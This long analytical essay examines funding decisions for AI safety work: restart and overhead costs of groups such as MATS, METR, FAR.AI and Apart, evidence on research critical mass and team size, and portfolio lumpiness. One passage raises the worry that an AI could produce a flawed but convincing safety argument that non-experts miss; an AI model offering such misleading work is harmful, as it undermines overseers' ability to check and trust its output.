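Research at AI companies has sped up while people stay in charge. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI assistance, and Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes this as evidence against economists who expected a shortage of computing power to limit the benefits of extra research labor almost immediately, though he thinks the shortage could still come later.

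Google DeepMind's statements are harder to reconcile. In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that the company saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. On November 29, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, so he may have been describing faster work by people who were still steering most of it.

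The 88% figure counts how often a person was involved in a code change, whether for a minute or a week, so the funder can't use it to estimate how many engineers a restarted program could do without. But if a leading AI company still needs people for most of its code changes, she shouldn't plan on a program with no technical staff.

### What AI would save in a restart

Engineering is the cost that AI labor is most likely to reduce. Jurkovic concluded in his reply to Nesov that it makes sense to put off projects that need a lot of engineering until engineering becomes cheap compared with other work. A funder might therefore close a team that builds research software and expect to replace its output later for much less. AI can also draft grant applications, policies and summaries of past research, so a new organization would spend fewer months on paperwork and reading.

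Renting AI labor also turns some fixed costs into costs that vary with the amount of work. A group has to pay an engineer's salary even in a quiet month, but it would pay little that month for AI billed by use. That would lower a program's minimum viable scale as well as its restart cost.

Suppose AI reduced the cost of restarting the theory group from $5 million to $1 million, and the delay from two years to six months. Keeping a core would then save the funder $2.5 million if she needed the group again, instead of $11 million. At a 10% annual chance of needing the group, she should pay at most $250,000 a year to keep the core, a third of what it costs. If AI can realistically reduce the cost and delay this much, she should close the group completely.

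They probably aren't realistic for theory yet. AI could make it cheaper to register a new organization and might help with the search for a topic, but someone still has to choose the topic, and METR's results suggest that AI is weakest at this kind of judgment. AI also can't easily supply a director whom donors and other researchers trust. If the group needs a company's unreleased models, it has to earn that company's trust too. Computing could become a larger expense as AI replaces salaried staff, especially if companies are competing for the same chips.

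Another obstacle is whether the AI can be trusted. Some of Nesov's readers objected that he was relying on AI to settle that question. If an AI produces a flawed safety argument that looks convincing, people who don't understand the field may not notice. One reader concluded that, if AI will soon take over research, people should focus now on finding ways to check an approach and learning whether it can work at all. A funder who had let all her theorists go would struggle to do either.

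AI labor may also be less useful than she expects when she needs it. She would reopen the theory group because transformative AI had taken longer than expected. If the delay came from stalled progress, the AI researchers she was counting on might not exist. Models at least as good as today's could still help with code and drafting, but she shouldn't assume another two years of 3.6-month doublings. If governments had deliberately slowed AI development, capable models might exist under rules that restricted their use.

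If she closes the group, she could at least pay for an orderly ending. Three more months of full funding would cost about $625,000, less than the core costs in a year. The theorists could use the time to write down which problems remain open, what they tried that failed, and how to tell whether a proposed solution is right. Failed attempts rarely appear in published papers, so later researchers, human or AI, would otherwise have to rediscover them.

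## What it costs to start and run AI safety organizations, labs and training programs

The theory group's $1 million founding cost and $500,000 of overhead are invented figures. Real ones are hard to find because nonprofits' accounts divide spending into pay, grants and other expenses, without separating the costs that rise with the number of researchers from those that don't. But headcounts, tax filings and fundraising appeals allow rough estimates.

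### How small a working group can be

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 69 organizations that do technical AI safety research and estimates that they employ 629 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in total. The first version estimated 645 FTEs because it listed Apart Research twice. Three of the organizations had closed by September 2025, and the other 66 varied widely in size.

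| Size of group | Active groups | Share of groups | FTEs | Share of FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 38 | 58% | 128 | 21% |
| 6 to 10 | 13 | 20% | 117 | 19% |
| 11 to 20 | 9 | 14% | 149 | 25% |
| More than 20 | 6 | 9% | 210 | 35% |

The median group has five people. About two-thirds of the groups, including ARC with four people, have fewer than ten, so they could do nothing useful if ten were the minimum. Policy and advocacy groups are a little larger, but 19 of the 45 in McAleese's other table have five people or fewer. The minimum viable scale in AI safety therefore seems to be a handful of people, at least for some kinds of work.

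Some of the small groups have help that the table doesn't show. Five of the 38 are professors' research groups, whose universities provide offices, accountants and often students. One is a team at Meta, one is a British government agency, and two are individual researchers. Many of the other 29 are too new to tell whether they will last. Of all 38, 16 started in 2024 or 2025. Another 18 started in 2022 or earlier, so a small group can survive for about three years or more.

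The table doesn't show how likely a small group is to survive, because a three-person group that folded after a year would probably never have made the list. Headcounts also don't show whether small groups do worse research.

The counts are also rough. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made "an intuitive guess". He estimates that FAR.AI, a research lab, has 15 people, but its advertisement for a *Finance Analyst* mentions more than 30 staff. He estimates 30 people at Apart, but its 2025 budget was for eight people. Errors that large could move a group from one row of the table to another, but they would change the overall picture only if most were in the same direction.

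McAleese estimates that the number of technical organizations has grown by 24% a year and the number of people in them by 21%. He assumed that every organization had always been its present size, so the estimates can't show how much of the field's growth came from existing groups getting larger rather than from new ones.

Figures for 2026 are less complete. In March, Olson (2026) roughly estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people working on safety at AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight.

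### What another researcher costs

The best way to separate overhead from the cost of adding people is to compare two budgets for the same organization at different sizes. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives two possible budgets for 2026, one of $4.1 million for 12.93 FTEs and one of $5.1 million for 16.02. The extra people would cost about $324,000 each, slightly more than the average of $317,000 in the smaller budget. Taken literally, these figures imply that Forethought has no overhead.

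That can't be right, since an organization needs someone to do its accounts. Part of the explanation is that the budgets are rounded to the nearest $100,000, so overhead could be as high as about $400,000. The larger budget may also include more money for fellowships and events, which would make each new researcher look more expensive than she is. If fellowships and events accounted for $200,000 of the extra million, each added person would cost about $259,000 and overhead would be about $750,000.

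Overhead is therefore probably less than a fifth of Forethought's smaller budget. The invented theory group spends a fifth of its $2.5 million on overhead, so its figures are plausible but a little pessimistic. But Forethought's figures describe growth from 13 people to 16. A group that shrank from 13 to four would still need someone in charge, so overhead could be a much larger share of its remaining budget.

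Apart is much cheaper to run. Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — Annual Budget* breaks down Apart's 2025 fundraising target of $954,800. Eight FTEs would cost $691,200, or $86,400 each, and programs would cost $156,000. The remaining $107,600, about 11%, would cover indirect costs and fiscal sponsorship. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that lends a project its legal status and handles its accounts, usually for a percentage of the money the project receives. A project that pays a percentage owes less if its funding shrinks, and it has no accounts department of its own to keep paying for.

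### Empirical labs and their computers

METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a summary of its tax filing. Salaries and wages were $4.1 million, half the total. The summary doesn't show how much of the other half was spent on computing.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an imperfect comparison because, though long known for theory, it was moving into advocacy in 2024. MIRI's *Form 990* (2025) shows spending of $6.5 million that year, including $4.9 million (75%) on pay. MIRI's pay figure includes benefits and METR's doesn't, so the real difference is smaller than it looks, but METR probably still spent more than MIRI on things other than staff.

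Labs don't seem to cost more per person than Forethought. METR's 2024 spending divided by McAleese's later estimate of 31 staff is $266,000 per person. Impala's *FAR AI INC* puts FAR.AI's 2024 budget at about $7.1 million, or $237,000 per person for 30 people. Both organizations probably had fewer staff in 2024 than when these headcounts were made, so the true figures may be higher.

Neither set of accounts shows how much spending would remain if the research stopped. If six of FAR.AI's 30 people worked in management or operations, they would cost about $1.4 million a year. A new lab also has to spend money before it produces results. Four people at $250,000 a year each who needed six months to get their first result would cost $500,000, plus computing.

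Computing costs have risen fast. MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers by pairing them with experienced mentors, publishes a computing allowance that is a useful guide. For its winter 2027 program, each fellow on a technical track can use up to $16,000 a month. At the full allowance, three researchers would use $144,000 of computing in a three-month project, and one researcher would use $192,000 in a year, about as much as a salary. A theorist who works mostly with pen and paper needs little computing.

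A lab that rents its computers can run half as many experiments for about half the price, so expensive computing doesn't necessarily prevent a lab from operating at a small scale. The fixed cost is paying the staff who keep the systems working, and a lab that buys its own machines also has a set-up cost.

### How organizations get started

Several well-known groups avoided most of the usual founding costs by starting inside another organization, or with volunteers.

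- CLR began in July 2013 and spent nothing that year, because volunteers did all the work. In 2014, Center on Long-Term Risk reports, it spent $28,422.
- FAR.AI began in July 2022 as a project of a fiscal sponsor, Players Philanthropy Fund, and incorporated that October, according to its page *We are committed to transparency*.
- MATS had a fiscal sponsor, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, until 2024, according to MATS's *Financial Transparency* page.

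METR started as a team within ARC. Its net assets at the end of 2024 exactly equaled that year's surplus, so it seems to have begun the year with no reserves of its own. Several of its senior staff also received part of their pay from a related organization.

Low early spending figures, such as CLR's, don't include what founders give up. EA Funds, which makes grants to early projects, notes that most founders face months of uncertain fundraising when they could have a secure job. Someone who forgoes a $200,000 salary for six months loses $100,000 that doesn't appear in an organization's accounts. Two paid researchers who spend a year choosing a topic cost about $500,000, at $250,000 each. The hypothetical $1 million founding cost is therefore high but not unreasonable for a group that wants to start at full size.

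Cheaper founding gives the funder with $5 million more reason to close the theory group, while cheaper overhead gives her more reason to keep funding both programs. If she could refound the group for $250,000 instead of $1 million, the closing trigger in Dixit's model would rise from about $1.9 million to $2.1 million. At a 65% chance of short timelines, the group's work is worth $1.9 million a year to her, so she should close the group. If each program's overhead were $250,000 instead of $500,000, then under the model with two fixed costs she should fund both until her probability of short timelines reached 81%, up from 74%.

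A group refounded for $250,000 would also need time to grow to full size, and the low starting cost doesn't include that delay.

### MATS and the cost of a training program

MATS is the clearest example of a program with a large fixed cost and a known cost for each additional fellow. Kidd, its chief executive, put the latter at $40,800 in 2026. At the time, MATS supported 100 fellows twice a year and hoped to expand its winter and summer programs to 120 fellows each and add a third program in the autumn.

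The $40,800 seems to cover little beyond what the fellow receives. In summer 2026, MATS gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing over twelve weeks. That left $13,800 for housing, meals, travel and everything else. Three months in Berkeley could easily use that up, leaving almost nothing for a research manager's salary.

We can estimate MATS's fixed costs by subtracting its spending on fellows from the donations it receives. The cash donations that MATS lists for 2025 add up to about $20.9 million. At $40,800 each, 200 fellows would account for $8.2 million. About three-quarters of fellows stay on for a funded extension of six to twelve months. If 150 did so for six months, at the same monthly rate for stipends and computing, that would cost another $8.8 million and leave about $4 million for fixed costs. This estimate is very rough, because nothing would be left if the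 average extension lasted nine months, and some of the donations may have been for 2026.

MATS's staff list gives a second estimate of its fixed costs. In 2026, MATS listed 71 staff, not counting outside board members. At least 28 are research managers, and MATS needs more of them as it takes more fellows. Another 19 work in operations, community support or computing, and some of their work also grows with the number of fellows. The other 24 include executives and the heads of finance, security and recruitment. If each person costs $150,000 a year, those 24 cost $3.6 million a year. Adding the 19 operations, community support and computing staff brings the total to about $6.5 million.

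A reasonable guess is that MATS has $3.5 million to $6.5 million of annual overhead. If overhead is $5 million and there are 200 fellows, it adds $25,000 to the average cost per fellow. A donor can fund one more fellow for much less than the average cost, but only because other donors have already paid for the organization.

Running a third program each year spreads that overhead across more fellows. MATS ran its first autumn program in 2026, and it lasted ten weeks. Together with its two twelve-week programs, MATS now has fellows in its main program for 34 weeks a year, up from 24. If each of the three programs had 120 fellows and overhead stayed at $5 million, overhead per fellow would fall to about $14,000.

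MATS's staff probably grew. McAleese estimated it at 20 in September 2025, and 71 is far more even if his estimate was low. Costs that look fixed when a program adds ten fellows may rise when it adds a hundred. MATS needed new managers, a larger London office and a head of security. In August 2026, it also launched a residency that supports researchers for six to 24 months, so not all the new staff run the fellowships.

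The cost of adding a fellow has also risen. The computing allowance rose from $12,000 for the whole summer program to $8,000 a month in autumn 2026, then to as much as $16,000 a month for winter 2027. A technical fellow who used the full winter allowance for twelve weeks would spend about $44,000 on computing, more than Kidd's figure for the entire fellowship. With the new stipend of $6,400 a month and the same $13,800 for other costs, the total comes to about $76,000.

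Funders can still pay for this kind of training in fairly small units, though not always one fellow at a time. Open Philanthropy recommended about $2.3 million for the research projects of one winter cohort. A training program also doesn't need to be as elaborate as MATS. AI Safety Camp quotes Mowshowitz in an appeal. He thinks the camp's format can achieve a lot for its cost and would start there if he were funding a program of this kind.

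### One fund closes and another opens

Grantmakers have fixed costs too. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) began in 2017 and made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, an average of about $43,000. It was often the first funder of a new project. In August 2026 its managers stepped back and closed it, and EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund with a new team.

EA Funds chose not to keep the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) going under new managers, though the fund still had money, applicants and a legal home. The fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains why. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, thought its record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people, so a new team using the name would start with a reputation it hadn't earned. He and his colleagues also had other work they considered more valuable, and they were tired of the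 legal complications of unusual grants.

This fixed cost doesn't appear in a budget. A fund can easily give away 30% less money, but it can't easily keep 70% of its managers' judgment, especially if they all want to leave together.

The new team kept EA Funds' legal structure and grants database, and Parikh became an adviser. The LTFF gave the team about $900,000, a quarter of the LTFF's remaining balance, so that it could make grants before raising its own money. The outgoing managers kept control of the other $2.8 million, most of it for existing applicants and a new joint funding platform, Lightcone Commons. EA Funds still warned applicants to expect slower replies for the first few months. If two people earning $150,000 a year each did little useful work for four months, the restart would have cost about $100,000.

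According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, the fund typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely exceeds $300,000. It has one full-time head and is hiring another grantmaker. If each cost $150,000 a year, the two would cost $300,000 a year, before any share of EA Funds' operations staff. That would be 30% of the fund's first $1 million but only 6% of $5 million, so the fund has a strong reason to grow if it can find enough good projects. Lightcone Commons charges a percentage, normally 3% for its platform and 2% for the people who evaluate projects. It expects to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round.

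EA Funds notes that the smallest grants are often all-or-nothing. A first grant of $25,000 can determine whether a pilot happens, and half that amount might achieve nothing. This is a reason to fund each pilot fully, but the funder can still adjust a $5 million budget gradually, because adding or dropping one pilot changes it by only half a percent.

### More money than organizations

EA Funds expects AI safety to run short of organizations before it runs short of money. It cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that fortunes made from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give. Ransohoff expects much of the early spending to be on making the arrival of advanced AI go well, and thinks the next 12 to 18 months will matter most for whether enough organizations exist to use the money.

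McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worked on AI safety in 2025, including policy and advocacy. At $300,000 each, they would cost about $330 million a year, less than 1% of Ransohoff's lower figure. Companies and governments pay many of those people, so donors cover only part of that. If the number of people grew by 21% a year, it would take more than three and a half years to double, longer than the funder's entire short scenario.

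Some organizations receive money faster than they spend it. METR took in $13.6 million in 2024 and spent about 60% of it. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments made in 2025 worth more than four times the lab's 2024 budget. These organizations may be limited in how much more money they can use well, or they may be keeping reserves out of ordinary caution. A lab with two years of funding in reserve can hire people who wouldn't leave a secure job for a six-month grant.

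EA Funds thinks the field has many programs that train people and too few that help them found organizations. It expects more people to try founding one if they can get early funding quickly, though it doesn't think money can create good founders. It also expects most of its grants to achieve little and a few to achieve a great deal. EA Funds is raising money for this purpose, so it has a financial interest in the argument. But Coefficient Giving seems to see a similar gap, since it is looking for founders through Project Tailwind to build institutions around AI safety problems that nobody has taken responsibility for.

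Parikh is less convinced that the field mainly needs more grant evaluators. He thinks a bigger problem is noticing important ideas others have overlooked and acting on them quickly. He argues that full-time grantmakers may be worse at this because they spend little time building organizations or doing research. The new fund has chosen full-time staff anyway, for speed and reliability.

Programs can also spend more on computing. If 100 fellows each used $16,000 of computing a month, they would spend $1.6 million a month without MATS hiring any more researchers. This raises the amount of money the field can spend, but it adds to absorptive capacity only if people learn more from the larger experiments.

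A shortage of organizations is mostly a problem for very large donors. If the funder moved $750,000 away from the theory group, she could pay for about 18 more MATS fellows at Kidd's price, or ten at the higher price. She could instead make ten early grants of $75,000. These options would train people or start projects rather than produce evaluations immediately, so if timelines are short, she would still have to ask whether they would produce results in time.

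### Costs by type of program

Figures below marked "est." are estimates based on the assumptions above. The set-up figures assume a small start, and starting at the current size of MATS or METR would cost far more.

| Type of program | Set-up cost | Annual overhead | Smallest working example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot project | $25,000 first grant | Close to zero (est.) | One person (est.) |
| Theory or strategy group | $28,000 in CLR's first year of spending; $500,000 for two paid researchers choosing a topic (est.) | Up to $750,000 at 13 people (est.) | ARC, 4 people (est.) |
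| Empirical lab | $500,000 plus computing (est.) | $108,000 at Apart; $1.4 million at 30 people (est.) | Apart, 8 people on a planned $955,000 |
| Training program | $300,000 for four staff preparing for six months (est.) | $3.5 million to $6.5 million at MATS today (est.) | MATS in 2025, about 20 staff (est.) |
| Grantmaking fund within an existing charity | $100,000 (est.) | $300,000 plus shared operations (est.) | Transformative AI Fund, 2 grantmakers once fully staffed and about $1 million |

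## Whether research groups have a critical mass

The theory group's $2.5 million budget covers $500,000 of overhead and eight researchers at $250,000 each. A cut to $1.75 million would leave enough for the same overhead and five researchers. The funder needs to know whether five researchers could do work as good as eight do, and whether the group would still exist in a few years. People who say that research groups need a "critical mass" often mean both that smaller groups do worse work and that they are less likely to survive, but there is far more evidence about quality than about survival.

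### Counting the links in a group

The best-known attempt to measure critical mass borrows its methods from statistical physics. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *The extensive nature of group quality*, assumed that a group's strength comes partly from its members and partly from the links between them. A group of N people has N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs. Three people form three pairs and six people form 15, so doubling the group multiplies the links by five. If a is the average strength of a person working alone and b is what an average link adds, the group's total strength S and its quality s, meaning strength per person, are

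```
S = aN + b·N(N − 1)/2
s = S/N = a + b(N − 1)/2
```

Quality therefore rises in a straight line as the group grows. It can't do so forever, because nobody can work closely with 200 colleagues. Above some size Nc, the group splits into subgroups, and a new member forms close links only within her own. The subgroups still help one another a little, so Kenna and Berche expect two straight lines that meet at Nc, with the second one flatter:

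```
s = a₁ + b₁N    if N ≤ Nc
s = a₂ + b₂N    if N ≥ Nc
```

They call Nc the upper critical mass. To find a lower one, Nk, they asked where an extra researcher would add the most strength. Suppose quality stops rising altogether at Nc. In a group larger than that, another person adds a₂, which equals a₁ + b₁Nc because the lines meet. In a smaller group she adds a₁ + 2b₁N, since she also improves her colleagues' work. The smaller group gains more if 2N is greater than Nc, so

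```
Nk = Nc/2
```

A group is below Nk when its next recruit would do more good in a large group. The derivation doesn't address whether such groups survive, although Kenna and Berche describe them as vulnerable to extinction. It also doesn't imply that quality collapses below Nk. Berche, Holovatch and colleagues (2015) say in *Academic research groups* that good research is possible at any size, and that a group would barely notice passing the lower critical mass.

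### What the British assessments showed

Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, tested the model on the UK's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, in which expert panels graded the work of university groups to inform government funding. They converted each group's grades into a score out of 100, using the weights in England's funding formula. World-leading work counted in full, the next grade counted three-sevenths and the one below that a seventh. They then plotted scores against staff numbers and fitted a pair of lines. They give results for about two dozen disciplines, including these four.

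| Discipline | Groups | Lower critical mass | Upper critical mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 37 | 2 or fewer | 4 or fewer |
| Applied mathematics | 45 | 6.2 ± 0.9 | 12.5 ± 1.8 |
| Physics | 42 | 12.7 ± 2.4 | 25.4 ± 4.8 |
| Computer science (three candidates) | 81 | 5.6, 16.3 or 24.6 | 11.3, 32.5 or 49.1 |

On the fitted line for applied mathematics, a group of four scores about 15 and a group of 12 scores about 35, so the larger group has seven times the total strength with three times the people. Above the upper critical mass, each additional person raises the score by about 0.4 points instead of 2.5. In physics, the line is almost flat above 25 people. Lancaster, which submitted 26 physicists, had the highest score in the country, ahead of Cambridge, which submitted 141.

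In pure mathematics, scores rise at a constant rate of only about half a point per additional person across the whole range of group sizes. The smallest group had four members, so Kenna and Berche infer that any upper critical mass is four or less. This fits a discipline in which people mostly publish alone or in pairs.

In computer science, three different breakpoints fit almost equally well, each explaining 41% to 45% of the variation in scores. Kenna and Berche suggest that the discipline combines several kinds of work, each with its own natural group size. Alternatively, the data may be too noisy to locate a breakpoint.

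Even in applied mathematics, a smooth curve fits nearly as well as two lines. In *Statistics of statisticians*, Kenna and Berche (2011) report that the lines explain 74.2% of the variation and a logarithmic curve explains 72.8%. They prefer the two lines because they can derive them from a theory of how people work together. The choice matters little to a funder. If the score per person rises with size at all, even logarithmically, total strength grows faster than headcount, so the group has increasing returns.

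The rule that the lower critical mass is half the upper one is less robust, because it assumes that quality stops rising at Nc, and in applied mathematics quality keeps rising slowly beyond that point. On the fitted lines, adding one person to a group of 30 raises its total strength by about 56 points. A small group would need more than ten members, rather than the six the rule gives, to gain as much from another person.

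Kenna and Berche also looked at France's 2008 evaluation, which covered only 41 institutions and gave each large cluster of teams a single mark. Once they put both countries' results on a common scale, quality rose with size in much the same way in each, but the French data were too coarse to reveal a breakpoint.

### Does size improve quality?

Good departments attract staff and money, so quality could be causing size. Kenna and Berche reply that quality would then keep rising with size, without a bend, until it reached the maximum score. That isn't a very strong reply, because recruitment could produce a bend too. Once a department can hire almost anyone it wants, growing further won't bring it better applicants.

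Assessors may also favor large departments. Kenna and Berche doubt that this explains the pattern, since they found breakpoints in subjects as different as archaeology and European languages, whose assessors probably don't have the same prejudices. But panels in every subject might underrate departments they have barely heard of, and that bias would fade as a department became well known.

A more basic problem is that each "group" is the staff a university chose to submit in one subject, not a working team. They may come from several departments or be only part of one. Universities have financial reasons to choose carefully. Research Professional News found a huge spike in submissions to the next exercise, in 2014, just below the sizes at which a university had to supply another case study of its research's impact. The 2008 figures have no such spike, but the 2014 spike makes the analysis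 hard to repeat on later data.

In *Research groups*, Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015) studied 398 leaders of British life-science labs. Larger labs published more, but a lab twice the size published less than twice as many papers, and size was barely related to citations. They concluded that funders should support more leaders with small labs, unless a postdoc or student costs less than a fifth as much as a leader.

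Small labs can do well even if Kenna and Berche are right about critical mass. A biology department at their upper critical mass has about 21 staff, many of them running their own labs, and small labs may do well because they have so many others nearby. A four-person nonprofit in its own office doesn't have those neighbors.

*Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research*, a literature review, reports similar evidence. Of 13 studies that reached a single conclusion about universities or research institutes, nine found increasing returns. Of 12 such studies about research teams, three found increasing returns, three found diminishing returns, three found constant returns, two found that a medium size was best, and one was unclear.

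### Papers by small and large teams

Other studies measure team size by counting a paper's authors. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017; published in *Nature* in 2019) uses a "disruption index". A paper scores close to 1 if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on, as if it had replaced that work, and close to −1 if they nearly always cite both. Across more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects, small teams produced more disruptive work. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, and 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers that the same scientist wrote in teams of different sizes.

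Wu and colleagues found that small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones, which may weaken the case for funding small teams. They suspect that the cause may be cautious reviewers or the need to stick to a funded proposal.

The effect is also small. Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, ran 60 equally defensible versions of the analysis. In 58 of them, small teams were significantly more disruptive, but even the largest estimate was less than 2% of a standard deviation per additional member. On the average estimate, teams of two and seven differ by about 5% of a standard deviation. The gap between a median author and one at the 90th percentile is 30% of a standard deviation, so who is on the team matters much more than how large it is.

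The measured effect of team size also depends on the citation period. Some critics who counted only the citations from a paper's first five years found that larger teams were more disruptive. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, reproduced that result and then showed that it reverses over ten years or more, because small teams' work takes longer to attract attention. If they are right, a funder who reviews a small team after three years will tend to underrate it. But a funder who thinks transformative AI is three years away may be right to care less about that team's work.

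In October 2026, Huang and Xie argued in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that the whole effect comes from how the index works. Large teams cite more references, and the longer a paper's reference list, the more likely later authors are to cite something on it, which lowers the paper's score. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until small and large teams had lists of similar length, large teams were more disruptive. They got the same result with a new index that compares a paper with one reference at a time.

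Lin, Yang and Wu replied the same month, in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026), that the new index classifies almost every important paper as disruptive. Of the 107 Nobel Prize papers that the original index classifies as developing earlier work, the new one classifies 106 as disruptive. They also found that, among papers with equally long reference lists, large teams are still more likely to produce work that strongly develops earlier ideas. This is good evidence about large teams, but it doesn't show that small teams produce more of the most disruptive papers.

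Research on impact rather than disruption mostly finds diminishing returns to team size. *Faster alone vs. further together* (2026) covers about 1.5 million papers written in response to crises, whose impact grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of authors. *Synergy, not size* (2025) weighs the benefits of larger teams against the effort of coordinating them, and finds a best team size in only some disciplines, including physics and philosophy.

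A funder can't infer from any of this how large an organization should be, because a researcher at a lab of 30 can write a paper alone and four people at a nonprofit can write one with 20 outside coauthors.

### How a good small group can end

A group of three may do excellent work and still end because one member takes another job. Suppose each member has a 20% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others. The chance that all three stay through a given year is 0.8³, or about 51%, so the chance that at least one leaves is about 49%. The chance that all three leave that year is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

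If each of the three members has essential knowledge that the others can't take over, the group has roughly an even chance of ending in any given year. If any one of them could hire new colleagues and carry on, the annual risk is below 1%. Most groups are in between. The middle column of the table shows the risk for a group that needs at least two of its current members to continue.

| Members | At least one leaves | Fewer than two remain | All leave |
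|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 10% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 89% | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |

Growing from three people to five makes a group much less likely to shut down if its members can cover for each other, but it doesn't help a group that depends on its director. If she has a 20% chance of leaving each year and nobody could replace her, the group has at least a 20% chance of shutting down each year, whether it has three members or 30.

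Colleagues may also leave together. If there is a 5% chance each year that a quarrel, a lost grant or a job offer to the whole team removes everyone at once, a group of five is more than a hundred times as likely to lose all its members as the table suggests.

There is little direct evidence on how a group's size affects its survival. Kenna and Berche note that the smallest chemistry group in the British data had ten members, and suppose that smaller ones had died out. They also cite a study of physicists' coauthorship networks, in which teams with more than about 20 members differed from smaller teams in how long they lasted. Neither observation gives a minimum size for a group that has steady funding. Many AI safety groups with five or fewer members have lasted three years or more.

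### When whole fields take off

Even healthy groups may belong to a field too small to replace the people it loses. Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, modeled the growth of a field like an epidemic, as *The power of a good idea* had done for the spread of Feynman diagrams among physicists. The model divides people into those susceptible to an idea, those learning it, those publishing on it and those who have moved on. An idea spreads if R₀, the average number of people one active researcher brings into the field, is above 1.

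In six fields ranging from bird flu to quantum computing, R₀ was between 1.9 and 64. Newcomers typically took 1.4 to 5 years to start publishing, so recruiting for a new field is a slow way to prepare for short timelines.

The threshold in this model is a rate, so there is no minimum number of researchers. Ten people who each bring in two more can start a growing field, while a hundred who each bring in half a person on average cannot sustain one by recruitment alone. R₀ also depends on how long people stay active. In prion research it was 1.9, but it would have been about 0.9 if researchers had stayed active for half as long. A funder who lets grants lapse could therefore do lasting damage to a field, even if she later restores its budget.

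All six fields succeeded, so the model can't show how often fields fail. Quantum computing came closest to failing. A few people worked on it from the late 1960s, and for decades the number of new papers grew only in proportion to the number of new authors. After researchers found powerful quantum algorithms and ran the first experiments in the mid-1990s, each doubling of new authors came with about 2.6 times as many new papers. It seems more likely that these breakthroughs attracted researchers than that the field made them because it had grown large enough.

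Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, looked for the point at which chains of coauthors connect most of a field. They see this as a sign that the field's members share questions and methods. Bird flu research reached that point with 18 authors, cosmological inflation with 114, string theory with 915 and sustainability science with 6,285. This range is too wide for a funder to use these figures to set a target for a new field.

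Once a field is established, each additional researcher may add less to its progress. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) models a field in which researchers have to spend more of their time catching up as their colleagues advance faster. In this model, the field's speed grows with the square root of its size, so it needs four times as many people to move twice as fast.

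### What carries over to AI safety

Mathematics is the closest comparison for the theory group, but the estimates for pure and applied mathematics differ. If the group resembled applied mathematicians, cutting it from eight researchers to five would reduce its total strength by about 56%. If it resembled pure mathematicians, the loss would be about 40%, only slightly more than the 37.5% cut in headcount. The 56% figure is probably too pessimistic, since it assumes that the correlation between size and quality is entirely causal. However, the remaining five would have fewer colleagues nearby than mathematicians in a university department do.

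The funder could narrow the range by finding out how the theorists work. If they mostly prove results alone and meet to discuss them, a group of five may be nearly as good per person as a group of eight. If they rely on each other every week to find errors, she should expect a larger loss.

The evidence is too weak to support any particular minimum size for an empirical lab. Estimates of the lower critical mass in computer science range from about six people to 25. Kenna and Berche left engineering out because they found no clear pattern there, and much of a safety lab's work is engineering. Their data also come from a time when people wrote all their code themselves.

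For either kind of group, the funder can learn more about whether the group will survive by asking what would happen if any one member left than by counting its members. If losing one researcher would end the program, hiring someone who can learn that researcher's work would protect the program better than hiring two people with new specialties.

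## Whether lumpiness disappears when many projects and funders are added together

The funder with $5 million supports only two groups, so dropping one reallocates half her budget, while a foundation that supports fifty could drop one and reallocate 2%. By adding and dropping whole projects, the foundation could adjust its spending almost gradually, even if no single project could survive a cut. This is the main reply to the argument for corner solutions, and it is a good reply for a large funder choosing among many separate projects.

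### Fifty projects or three

Suppose every project costs $2 million and achieves nothing with less. One project can use either nothing or $2 million, while fifty can use any even number of millions up to $100 million. The possible totals are still $2 million apart, but that gap is only 2% of a $100 million budget.

The Shapley–Folkman theorem generalizes this idea. Ross Starr published Lloyd Shapley and Jon Folkman's result in 1969. Suppose a funder could pay for any fraction of a project and get the same fraction of its results. She would do best to fund the most cost-effective projects in full until her money ran out, leaving at most one project partly funded. If partial grants actually produce nothing, she loses at most the value of that one project, regardless of how many projects there are.

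Udell and Boyd (2014), in *Bounding Duality Gap for Separable Problems with Linear Constraints*, give an exact limit. If the projects share m limited resources, there is an allocation for which

```
loss ≤ ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₘ
```

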